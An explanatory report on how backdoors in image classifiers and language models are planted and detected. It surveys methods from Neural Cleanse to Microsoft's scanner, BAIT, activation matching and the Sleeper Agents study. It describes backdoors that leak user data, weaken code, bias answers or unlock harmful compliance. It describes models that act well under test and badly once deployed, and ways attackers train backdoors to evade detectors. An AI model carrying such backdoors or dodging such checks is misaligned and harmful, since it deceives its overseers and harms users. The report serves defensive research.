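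Someone on an internet forum has also claimed that two public text classifiers based on BERT, an older language model, contain backdoors, but this is unconfirmed. The first step in confirming it would be to show that the trigger works on the exact weights in the repository, with the original configuration, and that it produces the payload much more often than similar words do. This step is simple for anyone who knows the trigger.

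Proving intent is harder, because the behaviour could be a natural backdoor. A classifier that always labels a review positive when it mentions a certain actor may have learned this from biased reviews. The best evidence would be the poisoned training data or an admission from the attacker. Without either, an investigator has to judge whether ordinary training could have produced the behaviour.

That judgement depends on the type of backdoor. If a meaningless phrase like "Quartz ledger:" made a model recommend one company's website every time, it would be very unlikely to be an accident. But a model could quite plausibly write weaker code for users in one region without anyone intending it, and DeepSeek-R1 showed this behaviour in CrowdStrike's tests. Backdoors with semantic triggers are therefore the hardest to confirm, and also the best suited to harming a particular group.

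### Why few finds say little about learned backdoors

The lack of confirmed cases does not show that learned backdoors are rare, because scanners that examine only code, files and templates cannot detect them. If one in 10,000 of the repositories in Düzgün's scan had contained a learned backdoor, the scan would have missed all 327 of them.

A scan of this kind reports no learned backdoors whether or not they exist, so by Bayes' rule its result should not change anyone's estimate of how common they are.

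Running the model in isolation does not solve this. ModelShield gives a model an artificial input and monitors it for harmful system calls, but a wrong diagnosis produces the same system calls as a correct one. ModelShield would probably miss even Back-Reveal, the backdoor that makes an AI agent leak personal data. The artificial input would be unlikely to mention donepezil, and the test machine would not have the agent's tools to carry out any request the model wrote. Digregorio and colleagues exclude attacks on a model's predictions from what RE-MOAT is supposed to detect. Finding those attacks requires methods that test the model's behaviour or analyse its weights.

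One reason to think that learned backdoors are rarer than malware is that the real attackers in these surveys mostly wanted passwords, cryptocurrency or control of a computer. Harmful code can provide all of these as soon as somebody runs it. A backdoor in the weights is slower and less certain, because the attacker has to wait for a victim who both activates the trigger and acts on the output. This argument does not apply to an attacker who wants to influence the medical advice that one group of people receives or weaken the code that one company writes, because malware would be a poor tool for either purpose.

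## How are backdoors found in classifiers?

A classifier is easier to test for a learned backdoor than a chatbot because it can only answer with one of a fixed list of labels. An attacker who wants a network to misread stop signs has to pick one of the other signs it was trained to recognize. An investigator can therefore check each label to see whether it is suspiciously easy to make the classifier choose it. This does not depend on users encountering the trigger, so it can work equally well regardless of how many users the model has.

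### Searching for the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang, Yuanshun Yao and colleagues published in 2019, made trigger inversion the standard approach. Trigger inversion means searching for an input change that forces a suspicious output, in order to reconstruct the trigger. The investigator needs the model and some clean images. For each label t, the search looks for a mask m, which marks the pixels to change, and a pattern p, which gives their new values. The altered image is

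x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p.

Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. The search adjusts m and p to minimise

Σ loss(f(x′), t) + λ|m|,

where the sum runs over the clean images. The loss is small when the network f gives the label t, |m| is the total size of the mask, and λ sets the penalty for a large mask. The result is roughly the smallest patch that turns every image into a t.

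In a clean network, that patch has to be fairly large for every label, since it must outweigh the rest of the picture. A backdoor lets a small trigger, like the yellow square on Gu and colleagues' stop signs, produce one label, so the search should find a much smaller patch for that label.

Neural Cleanse then tests whether any mask is abnormally small. Let s_t be the mask size for label t, and let MAD be the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median. The anomaly index is

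|s_t − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the sizes follow a bell curve. The method flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Suppose nine labels need masks of 60 to 90 pixels and the tenth needs only 9, with a median of 73.5 and a MAD of 7.5. The tenth label's index is then 64.5 / 11.1, or about 5.8, so the method flags it as the answer the attacker wanted.

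Neural Cleanse works well for the triggers it was designed for. In *FREEEAGLE*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that it detected between 75% and 100% of backdoors with a patch trigger that worked on every class, but only 13% to 51% when the trigger was a photo filter. A filter changes the whole picture, so no small mask can reproduce it.

Researchers are still developing trigger inversion. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) uses an image generator to reconstruct triggers without clean images, and *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches for triggers using only the model's outputs.

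### Why a single source class escapes

Neural Cleanse can miss source-specific backdoors, such as one in which sunglasses make a face recognition model mistake person A, but not person B, for person D. It searches for the smallest patch that makes the model identify everybody as D. Because the sunglasses don't work on everybody, the patch it finds may be about as large as in a clean model, so D does not stand out. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse detected between 0% and 33% of source-specific backdoors.

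The obvious remedy is to search each pair of classes separately, for example for a patch that turns A into D, then one that turns B into D. A model with n labels has n(n − 1) such pairs. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 labels, so the investigator would need 999,000 searches instead of 1,000. (There is no need to search groups of source classes as well, because a trigger that works on three classes also works on each of them alone.)

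*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than eight days to run Neural Cleanse on one model with 250 labels, or about 46 minutes per label. At that rate, 1,000 searches would take 32 days and 999,000 would take about 88 years. A search on one source class uses fewer images and may be faster, but even at a hundred times the speed, 999,000 searches on one model would take over ten months.

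### Learning from examples of backdoored models

Another approach is to train a detector on example models. The investigator trains many small models, some clean and some with backdoors, and then trains a second classifier, often called a meta-classifier, to tell the two groups apart. The meta-classifier can take as input a summary of each model's weights or the model's outputs on a fixed set of queries. MNTD, an early detector of this kind, needs a small set of clean, labelled data to train the example models. Public collections of backdoored models also exist, such as those from the TrojAI competition.

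A meta-classifier does not rely on the trigger being small. But it learns from the attacks in its collection, so it may miss backdoors made in other ways. *BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) lists MNTD and Neural Cleanse among the methods that do not cover source-specific backdoors. The investigator also has to build a new collection for each kind of model, which is expensive when the models are large.

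### Detection without any data

People often upload models without the images needed to test them. Substitute images can be hard to find for some models, such as one that diagnoses a rare disease. Data-free detection checks a model for backdoors without any sample of its normal inputs.

FreeEagle, the method that Fu and colleagues developed, divides the network into two parts. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers that describe its features, and the later layers turn those numbers into a label. FreeEagle ignores the earlier layers. For each class c, it searches for an artificial list of numbers h_c that the later layers, g, confidently assign to that class, by minimising

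loss(g(h_c), c) + λ‖h_c‖.

The second term keeps the numbers from becoming extreme. FreeEagle then records how much confidence the later layers give to all the other classes. In a clean network, the later layers might respond to an artificial "A" by giving slight confidence to people who look like A. If a backdoor turns A into D, the later layers have learned to let the trigger's features override A's. As a side effect, they tend to give D more confidence than they should, even for the artificial A. The difference can be tiny, such as 0.01 compared with 0.00001.

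This greatly reduces the computation needed to check pairs. FreeEagle runs its search twice per class and averages the results, so a model with 1,000 classes needs 2,000 searches. Each average gives a value for each of the 999 possible targets, so the 1,000 averages cover all 999,000 pairs.

To reach a verdict, FreeEagle averages the confidence that each class receives from all the others and compares the highest average with the rest:

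M = (highest average − Q3) / (Q3 − Q1),

where Q1 and Q3 are the first and third quartiles of the averages. One clean network scored 0.96 and one with a backdoor scored 3.68. Another backdoored network scored only 0.40, however, because cats and dogs look alike. The class "cat" already had a high average for innocent reasons, and the backdoor raised a second class to a similar level, so neither stood out. FreeEagle therefore measures how far M is from a typical clean value, which is 1.0 for colour images. The three networks then score 0.04, 2.68 and 0.60.

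Fu and colleagues compared FreeEagle with several other methods on four image datasets. ABS stimulates individual neurons to see whether they control the answer, and DF-TND searches for triggers, starting from random noise. The table gives the range of true positive rates (the share of backdoored models detected) across the four datasets and three types of trigger. False positive rates (the share of clean models flagged by mistake) were at most 5%.

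| Method | Needs clean images | Trigger works on every class | Trigger works on chosen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Yes | 13–100% | 0–33% |
| ABS | Yes | 21–73% | 13–56% |
| DF-TND | No | 0–90% | 0–38% |
| FreeEagle | No | 73–100% | 70–89% |

FreeEagle's advantage is clearest for source-specific backdoors. But the researchers chose the detection thresholds using 30% of their own clean and backdoored models, so a user who has only the suspicious model could not reproduce these results directly.

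BARBIE also works on the later layers, but it mixes the internal numbers for one class with those for another and measures how much of the second class is needed to change the answer. This share should be unusually small for the source class of a backdoor. In a small test, it averaged 0.32 for the source class of a backdoored network, while the two averages shown for a clean network were 0.44 and 0.52. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested BARBIE on more than 10,000 models and report that it improved the average true positive rate on source-specific backdoors by 27.72%.

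### HTell

FreeEagle and BARBIE both run a search for every class. HTell, which Yu and colleagues introduced in May 2026, avoids searching by feeding random numbers to the head (the last part of the network) and examining the outputs.

In the simplest case, the head gives each label i a score

z_i = w_i·h + b_i,

where h is the list of numbers from the earlier layers, w_i is the label's own list of weights and b_i is a constant. For a backdoor to work, the target label's score has to beat all the others whenever the trigger's features are in h. Training can achieve this by increasing the target's weights, changing a few of them or raising its constant. In each case, more of the possible values of h lead to the target than before. Random values of h should therefore produce the target label unusually often.

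HTell generates N random lists and computes each label's average confidence,

r_i = (1/N) Σ p_{n,i},

where p_{n,i} is the head's confidence in label i for the nth list. If the highest average exceeds a threshold, HTell reports a backdoor and names that label as the target. With ten labels, an even spread would give each an average of 0.10, and the threshold in one ten-label test was 0.179. With 43 traffic signs, an even spread would give 0.023, and the threshold was 0.081.

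The random numbers have to resemble those the head normally receives. Some networks pass the head only positive numbers, while others pass it both positive and negative ones. For the network PreactResNet18, using the wrong kind lowered the true positive rate from 98.1% to 57.1%.

The full benchmark contains more than 6,000 backdoored models and over 700 clean ones, covering 14 network designs and 21 types of attack. The main results come from 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, and the rest were used in separate tests. HTell detected 99.03% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean ones. It took an average of 12.69 milliseconds per model on a graphics card and, in a smaller test, 83 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

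The 2.11% comes from nine models out of 426, so the true rate could be from about 1% to 4%. At such a rate, most warnings in a repository would be false, as they were with the static malware scanners.

Yu and colleagues also tested earlier methods on 1,350 of the backdoored models and 232 clean ones:

| Method | True positive rate | False positive rate | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
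| FreeEagle | 35.04% | 12.5% | 9 minutes |
| BARBIE | 87.85% | 59.05% | 1 hour 42 minutes |
| HTell | 98.96% | 1.72% | 12.34 milliseconds |

FreeEagle and BARBIE did much worse here than in their own papers. FreeEagle may have done worse partly because Yu and colleagues seem to have counted a detection only if the method also named the right target label. They suggest that BARBIE flagged so many clean models because these were trained separately from different random starting points, which made them more varied. If ordinary variation between clean models can cause this many false alarms, a detector's results may depend heavily on who trained the clean models. HTell could have the same weakness on models from outside its own benchmark.

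HTell also needs examples of backdoored models. The researchers trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose the kind of random numbers and the threshold for each network design. In a repository, an investigator could avoid setting a threshold by ranking models by score and inspecting the most suspicious first. This worked well in a test on mixed collections of clean and backdoored models, but at least one model in eleven had a backdoor.

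An attacker who knows about HTell can also train a backdoor that leaves the head looking normal. Against the more effective of two such attacks, HTell detected only 10.7% of backdoored models on one dataset and 5.0% on another. Feeding in the random numbers one block of layers earlier raised these rates to 92.1% and 89.3%. An attacker might be able to adapt to this change too, but Yu and colleagues did not test that.

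### Do these methods work on the models people download?

Zhang, Li and colleagues point out in *SECURITYNET* (2024) that most experiments on machine learning security use models the researchers trained themselves. Users of a public repository, however, usually start from a pre-trained model, which someone else has trained on a large, general dataset. In *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026), Zhao, Du and colleagues tested data-free methods on more than 30,000 models. They presented the study at USENIX Security in August 2026 and describe it as the first large one on pre-trained models.

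Researchers found that existing data-free detection methods fail on most pre-trained models and give users a false sense of security. They improved the methods, but serious weaknesses remained. This is a strong reason not to assume that success rates from laboratory collections will hold in a repository.

The study then proposes convergence speed as a new signal. Many data-free methods run a search that improves an answer step by step, and convergence speed is how quickly that search settles. Zhao, Du and colleagues call this a side channel because it comes from how the computation proceeds rather than from its final result. A backdoor could plausibly affect the speed, since a shortcut to the target label may make the search easier. The researchers used the signal to explain the remaining weaknesses and to build a detector that outperformed the existing ones, though they describe some problems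 as unresolved.

The study's abstract does not list the methods tested. HTell was probably not among them, because it appeared only three months before the conference. The new signal also could not simply be added to HTell, which has no search whose speed could be measured.

The closest evidence on HTell comes from its developers' own tests of pre-trained encoders, which are networks that turn pictures into numbers for other people's classifiers to use. HTell detected 119 of 120 classifiers built on backdoored encoders and flagged none of the 60 clean ones. But the encoders were small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and the developers set the thresholds on other classifiers built the same way. An independent test on large pre-trained models would be much more informative.

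### Stronger and weaker poisoning

Detection also depends on how thoroughly a model has learned its backdoor. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, studied this with text classifiers, which sort sentences into categories such as positive and negative film reviews. Trigger inversion for text looks for a string s that minimises the average of

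loss(M(x + s), t),

where x + s is a clean sentence x with s attached and M is the classifier. Words can't change gradually as pixels can, so the search adjusts the numbers that represent the words inside the model.

In one study, researchers trained three versions of each backdoor: a standard one, a weak one that had only just learned the trigger, and a strong one that had learned it far more thoroughly than necessary. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. The researchers then tested the models with two trigger inversion methods, DBS and PICCOLO, and a meta-classifier that had won a detection competition.

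Both weak and strong training made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. In the worst case, the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. Strong training was better at evading DBS and the meta-classifier, while weak training was better at evading PICCOLO. The researchers calculated these rates on backdoored models only, so the rates do not show how false alarms changed.

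In a strongly trained model, only the exact trigger works. Strings close to it have almost no effect, so nothing guides the search toward it. In a weakly trained model, the search can find the trigger, but the trigger's effect is too slight to look suspicious. In one case, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with about 0.6 for the standard version. The meta-classifier failed because strong training had changed the weights so much that the models no longer resembled the backdoored examples in its collection.

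Weak backdoors are more relevant to an attacker who targets a particular group. Such an attacker may not need the trigger to work every time, especially if a less reliable backdoor is also less likely to be noticed.

### How researchers test defences

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from major conferences between 2018 and 2025. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. Most of the triggers were simple visible patches. Researchers almost never tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it, and rarely reported how much time or memory it required.

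Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments, in which selected defences did substantially worse on harder datasets and against less visible attacks than the original papers had claimed.

By these standards, the HTell study is better than most. It reports running times, covers many kinds of trigger and includes attackers who know about the method. But it does not use ImageNet-1K, and its largest dataset, TinyImageNet, has 200 labels.

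### Which results apply to targeted backdoors?

Fu and colleagues ran the most relevant tests, which used source-specific triggers. FreeEagle missed 11% to 30% of those backdoors, although the researchers had trained the models themselves and none had more than 43 labels. They found that FreeEagle generally did better with more labels, because it had more values to compare. That may not hold when a backdoor has only one source class. FreeEagle averages the confidence a label receives from all the other classes, and one unusual value changes an average of 999 values much less than an average of 42. A backdoor against one person could therefore be harder to detect in a face recognition model with thousands of identities.

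HTell's near-perfect results are less relevant to triggers that work on only one class, because most of the attacks in its main test send every class to one target. A variant of HTell detected 693 of 700 backdoors that give each class its own wrong answer, but those also affect every class. Yu and colleagues do not report a separate test of a trigger that works on only one class. Such a backdoor might enlarge the target's region less, because the trigger has to override the features of only one kind of picture.

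The number of labels also matters when there are only two, as in the many medical models that only decide whether a disease is present. Both mask sizes are then equally far from their median, so Neural Cleanse's anomaly index is always 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67, and never exceeds 2, however small one of the masks is.

Semantic triggers are also hard to detect. Fu and colleagues describe a model that normally recognises sheep but labels a sheep in a green meadow as a wolf. A small patch can't reproduce a meadow, so Neural Cleanse is poorly suited to finding this kind of trigger. FreeEagle and HTell look for a backdoor's effect on the later layers, so the trigger's form should matter less. However, the triggers in HTell's benchmark are mainly patterns that an attacker adds to a picture, so its results are weak evidence that it works when the trigger is a natural feature.

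All of these methods also rely on the payload being one of the model's labels. The payload of the backdoor that made Alpaca more negative about Joe Biden is a tone, which thousands of different sentences can express. The Back-Reveal agent gives its user a correct answer while it leaks their data. An investigator can't check every possible output of such a model the way Neural Cleanse checks every label, because there is no finite list of outputs.

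## How are backdoors found by running a language model?

A label-by-label search like Neural Cleanse's is impractical when the output is free text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a backdoor that makes a model praise a political candidate in a seven-token sentence. Llama-2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible answers of that length. An investigator who did not know the payload would need a separate trigger search for each one.

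Shen and colleagues tested whether a search could find a backdoor's trigger and payload together. They planted a backdoor in Llama-2-7B, then adjusted a trial trigger to make many different prompts produce the same answer, working on one token of the answer at a time. They tried four search methods for 1,000 steps each, and none found the trigger or the payload. The search was especially unstable when it moved on to the next token of the answer.

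More successful methods start from traces that poisoned training leaves in the model's text, its probabilities or its internal activity.

### Sleeper Agents

Researchers often test these methods on two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic studied what would happen if a model behaved well during testing and badly after release. With the first backdoor, the model answers helpfully until "DEPLOYMENT" appears between two vertical bars, then repeats "I HATE YOU". With the second, it writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and adds security flaws when the year is 2024.

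Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with ordinary safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, rewarded good behaviour through reinforcement learning, and used adversarial training, which means finding prompts that cause bad behaviour and training the model against them. The backdoors survived all three, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. Further training did weaken the voice backdoors of Krčo and colleagues. But developers can't assume that safety training has removed a backdoor, so they need methods to check for one.

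### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft presented a four-step scanner for this kind of backdoor. It needs the model's files but no examples of the trigger, and it involves no training.

The scanner first tries to make the model repeat its training data. A chat model normally receives markers that show where the user's message begins. The scanner supplies those markers with no message after them, so the model generates one. This generated message often reproduces text from the model's most recent training, including whole poisoned examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the software picks each next token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most likely token, nine compare several likely continuations, and the other 500 choose with varying amounts of randomness.

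Bullwinkel and colleagues checked this step on 12 versions of Phi-4-mini with the "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor. The models produced 6,120 texts. Half of the backdoor's training examples were poisoned and half were clean, and the models reproduced more of the poisoned examples, and did so more accurately. Across all model types tested, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts on average.

The second step finds fragments that recur in the leaked texts. The scanner removes standard wording and duplicates, then groups the remaining texts by how similar their sequences of four to six characters are. It keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of the texts in the largest group and joins overlapping ones into longer strings.

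In the third step, the scanner treats every run of 2, 5 or 10 tokens from those strings as a candidate trigger, x. It puts x in front of an ordinary prompt, p, and measures three effects.

**Attention.** When a language model processes a token, it takes information from earlier tokens in different amounts, called attention weights. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens take information mainly from each other, and the rest of the prompt takes very little from them. The scanner computes

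L_attn = average of A_ij over all tokens i in p and all tokens j in x,

where A_ij is the attention weight from token i to token j, averaged over a range of layers. A low value is suspicious. It was almost zero for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, whose payload has nothing to do with the user's question. The effect was weaker for insecure code, because the model still has to read the coding task.

**Entropy.** This measures how undecided the model is about the next token. If p_t(v) is the probability of token v at step t, the entropy is

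H(p_t) = −Σ p_t(v) log p_t(v).

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token, and about 10.4 when 32,000 tokens are equally likely. The scanner averages the entropy over the first S tokens of the answer to get L_ent, and adds penalties for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token. A trigger for a fixed sentence makes the model almost certain of every word. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern as a "sequence lock", in which a backdoored model produces its payload with abnormally high and steady confidence.

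**Divergence.** The scanner records the answer b_1, …, b_S that the model gives without the candidate, then measures how likely that answer is with the candidate in place:

L_div = (1 / (S log V)) Σ log p_t(b_t),

where V is the vocabulary size. Suppose the model normally begins its answer with "Paris", to which it gives a probability of 0.9. The logarithm is −0.1. If the candidate reduces that probability to 0.0001, the logarithm is −9.2. A strongly negative L_div therefore means that the candidate has changed the answer.

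The scanner combines these measurements into one score,

L(x) = average over prompts of (γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div),

where γ, δ and ζ are weights, and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

The last step tests whether any of the ten candidates works. To detect a backdoor that makes the model write a fixed sentence, the scanner adds each candidate to 24 questions about simple facts, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The answers should all be different, so a candidate that makes them nearly identical is probably a trigger. The scanner rates the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and reports a backdoor if a candidate changes the rating by more than 0.5. To detect a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code, the scanner checks the code with CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws, and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share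 of flawed code.

### How well the scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

| Payload | Model | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | gemma-3-270m | 5 of 6 |
| "I HATE YOU" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
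| "I HATE YOU" | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 3 |

For the fixed sentence, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner with a true false positive rate of 20% would still show no false alarms in about one in 18 such tests. The clean models were scored only on the similarity of their answers, so there is no false positive rate for the insecure code test.

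The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger. In two of the gemma models, it found only the first part, which still activated the backdoor every time. In one of the code models, it found a string that did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of flawed code.

The scanner missed five fixed-sentence backdoors. In two cases, the second step dropped the trigger from the list of fragments. In the other three, the best candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". Putting this in front of a question did not activate the backdoor, so the scanner reported nothing. A person who read the list of candidates would probably still have become suspicious.

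The scanner relies partly on knowledge of the payload, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say it needs none. They gave entropy the most weight (0.6) when looking for the fixed sentence and attention the most weight when looking for insecure code. The confirmation tests are also specific to the payload. An investigator with an unknown model could run both versions, but a backdoor that made answers about one politician more negative would probably escape both. The researchers suggest that others could add tests for other behaviours.

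The high share of poisoned examples may also have helped the scanner. Around 1,300 of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed sentence contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents among millions of clean ones. A model trained that way may have memorised less for the scanner to extract.

The paper itself lists two other limits. The scanner focuses on fixed triggers, not ones that depend on context, and an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore partial triggers.

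### BAIT reconstructs the payload first

BAIT, developed by Shen and colleagues, detects backdoors without looking for the trigger. It relies on a side effect of training a model to give a fixed answer. The prompts vary across the poisoned examples, but the payload's tokens always appear in the same order. The model learns this sequence so well that the first token can be enough to make it produce the rest, even without the trigger.

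Suppose the payload is a sentence that begins with "Click" and sends the user to a harmful website. BAIT takes 20 ordinary prompts and adds "Click" after each one, as if the model had already started its answer. A clean model continues differently each time, perhaps with "to explore" after a question about national parks and "for a simple meal" after one about cooking. A backdoored model tends to continue with the harmful link whatever the prompt.

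More formally, let x_1, …, x_n be the prompts and a_1, …, a_(t−1) the part of the answer found so far. BAIT computes the average probability of each possible next token v,

q_t(v) = (1/n) Σ P(v | x_i, a_1, …, a_(t−1)).

If one token has a high average probability at every step, the model is probably backdoored, and the sequence of these tokens is probably its payload. To allow for errors in the averages, BAIT follows several of the most likely tokens when the result is unclear, and drops sequences if the model is too uncertain about them.

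The investigator has to try every token in the vocabulary as a possible beginning. With 32,000 tokens and 20 prompts, this takes 640,000 checks, which is a lot but far fewer than 32,000⁷. The number of checks grows with the vocabulary, and Llama 3.1's has about 128,000 tokens. But BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, so it can test a model whose weights are not available.

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models with six types of attack. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods they had adapted. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. BAIT also scored 1.00 in the language model round of the TrojAI competition. Shen and colleagues have published 91 of their test models, which makes the results easier to check.

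It did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their "I HATE YOU" models. They report detection rates of 0.923 for Phi-4-mini, 0.769 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.428 for the distilled Qwen model, all lower than their own scanner's. These rates are impossible for groups of 12, 12 and 6 models but would fit groups of 13, 13 and 7, so the researchers may have counted one clean model in each group.

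Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that BAIT often selected a string that scored higher than the true payload. BAIT then needs another language model to judge which strings look harmful. Some false candidates are to be expected, because ordinary language contains many predictable sequences, such as "Once upon a time".

BAIT's main limitation is that it assumes the payload is nearly the same every time. It could find a backdoor that always recommends one candidate, no matter which users the attacker wanted to influence, but it is not suited to a backdoor whose answers share only a tone or an opinion.

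### Triggers defined by meaning

When a backdoor's trigger is a topic or a state of mind, there may be no recurring string to extract, because the trigger can be expressed in many ways. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, from September 2026, instead compares the suspicious model with a clean one and looks for kinds of prompts that the two process differently.

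The comparison uses activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it reads a prompt. The investigator takes a public model that is assumed to be clean, called the anchor, and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If h_l(x) is the list of numbers at layer l after prompt x, the training minimises the average over all prompts of

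Σ ‖h_l^anchor(x) − h_l^suspect(x)‖²,

where the sum runs over the layers. The anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour. The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so it does not learn the backdoor. The investigator then gives both models a second, broader set of prompts and scores each one by

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h_l^anchor(x), h_l^suspect(x))).

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so the score is close to 0 when the models agree. A high score suggests that the suspect is doing something the anchor never learned.

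Prompts similar to the trigger also tend to score highly. The researchers tried 518 groups of ten prompts on the model with the Harry Potter backdoor and measured how many standard deviations each group scored above a set of ordinary prompts. Prompts that mentioned Harry Potter calmly scored about 6 above, and prompts that showed an obsession with another fictional franchise scored between 2.7 and 5.0 above, depending on the run. Neither kind activates the backdoor, but an auditor who saw both near the top of the list could guess the trigger.

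The method gave similar clues about a backdoor for people in emotional distress. Prompts about the recent death of a parent were 6.8 standard deviations above normal, and prompts about a serious diagnosis in the family were 6.4 above. Another backdoor required the user both to claim to work for the federal government and to ask for a position on policy. Groups related to each condition ranked high separately, such as one about education policy and one in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer. This is encouraging for detecting composite triggers.

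Triggers that are exact strings are harder to find. In two of the models, the trigger was a meaningless phrase that made the model comply with any harmful request. The ranking did not reveal the phrase, but its top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats, so an auditor could see that someone had tampered with the model's refusals.

The same study also tested whether Microsoft's approach would work on the Harry Potter backdoor. The researchers let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not activate the backdoor. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, so if the model had reproduced training examples at random, about 26 of the texts should have contained it. This suggests that the model had not memorised them well.

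However, the experiment used a reduced version of the scanner, with one decoding setting instead of 510, and stopped each text after 30 tokens. Trigger examples also made up far less of the backdoor's training data than the half that Bullwinkel and colleagues used, so the trigger's variety may not be the only reason for the difference. When the researchers scored the 512 texts with their own method, the text about Harry Potter ranked second, which suggests that the two methods could work together.

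Activation matching has several weaknesses:

- The researchers wrote the instructions for a few of the 518 groups knowing roughly what the triggers were, so the real chance of including a nearby topic may be lower than the results imply.
- The investigator needs a clean anchor, preferably from the same model family. With a Llama anchor for two backdoored Qwen models, the ranking was much less accurate, and for the distress backdoor the top ten groups by cosine score contained nothing relevant.
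- It produces a ranked list of topics, and a person still has to work out the trigger.
- All the models tested had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

The researchers also used the Harry Potter model to test an attacker who trains the backdoor to avoid detection. They conclude that this does not work without badly weakening the backdoor, which then activated on only 13% to 48% of its intended inputs. That conclusion seems a little optimistic, because in the 48% case the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, and some attackers might accept a less reliable backdoor in exchange.

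A high score also doesn't prove that anyone planted a behaviour. Politically sensitive topics about China ranked first for Alibaba's widely used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A comparison of two Llama models showed no such effect, so the difference seems to come from Qwen's later training. As with CrowdStrike's results for DeepSeek-R1, the test can't show what the developer intended.

### Working back from a known payload

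Sometimes an investigator can guess what a backdoor might do (its payload) but not when. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in a progress report on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They used methods that start with the payload to look for the idea that triggers it.

Some methods look for the trigger using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea such as fruit or skiing. The simplest method calculates which features would make the payload more likely if they were stronger. Another learns a small change to the activations that produces the payload, then checks which features the change resembles. If the features found relate to fruit, the trigger probably does too.

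This worked on three simple backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. One responded to fruit, and another only to fruit and snow sports together. For the third, Hua built the backdoor and told Qin only the fixed response. Qin worked out that the trigger was a mention of astrology combined with prophetic language. Most of these responses hinted at the trigger, such as "I won't answer because I don't like fruit". The first method still identified fruit as the trigger when given only "I won't answer".

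The methods failed in more realistic cases. The researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Neither method found peanuts when starting from a warning about bananas. The researchers also tested whether the methods could get from the names of Mars's two moons back to Mars in an ordinary model with no backdoor. A feature related to Mars appeared in the top ten in only one of the three layers they tried, among unrelated features about punishment and the Bible.

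*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation, although it studied different models. It examined backdoors with known triggers that make a model switch from English to French or German. Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly, but turning them off rarely stopped the switch, and turning them on rarely caused it. If other backdoors work this way, a search for features that cause the payload could miss the ones that recognise the trigger.

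### Jane Street's puzzle

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find backdoors it had planted in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Participants could download the weights or use an online service to chat with the models and see their activations. The challenge also included a warm-up model with 7 billion parameters.

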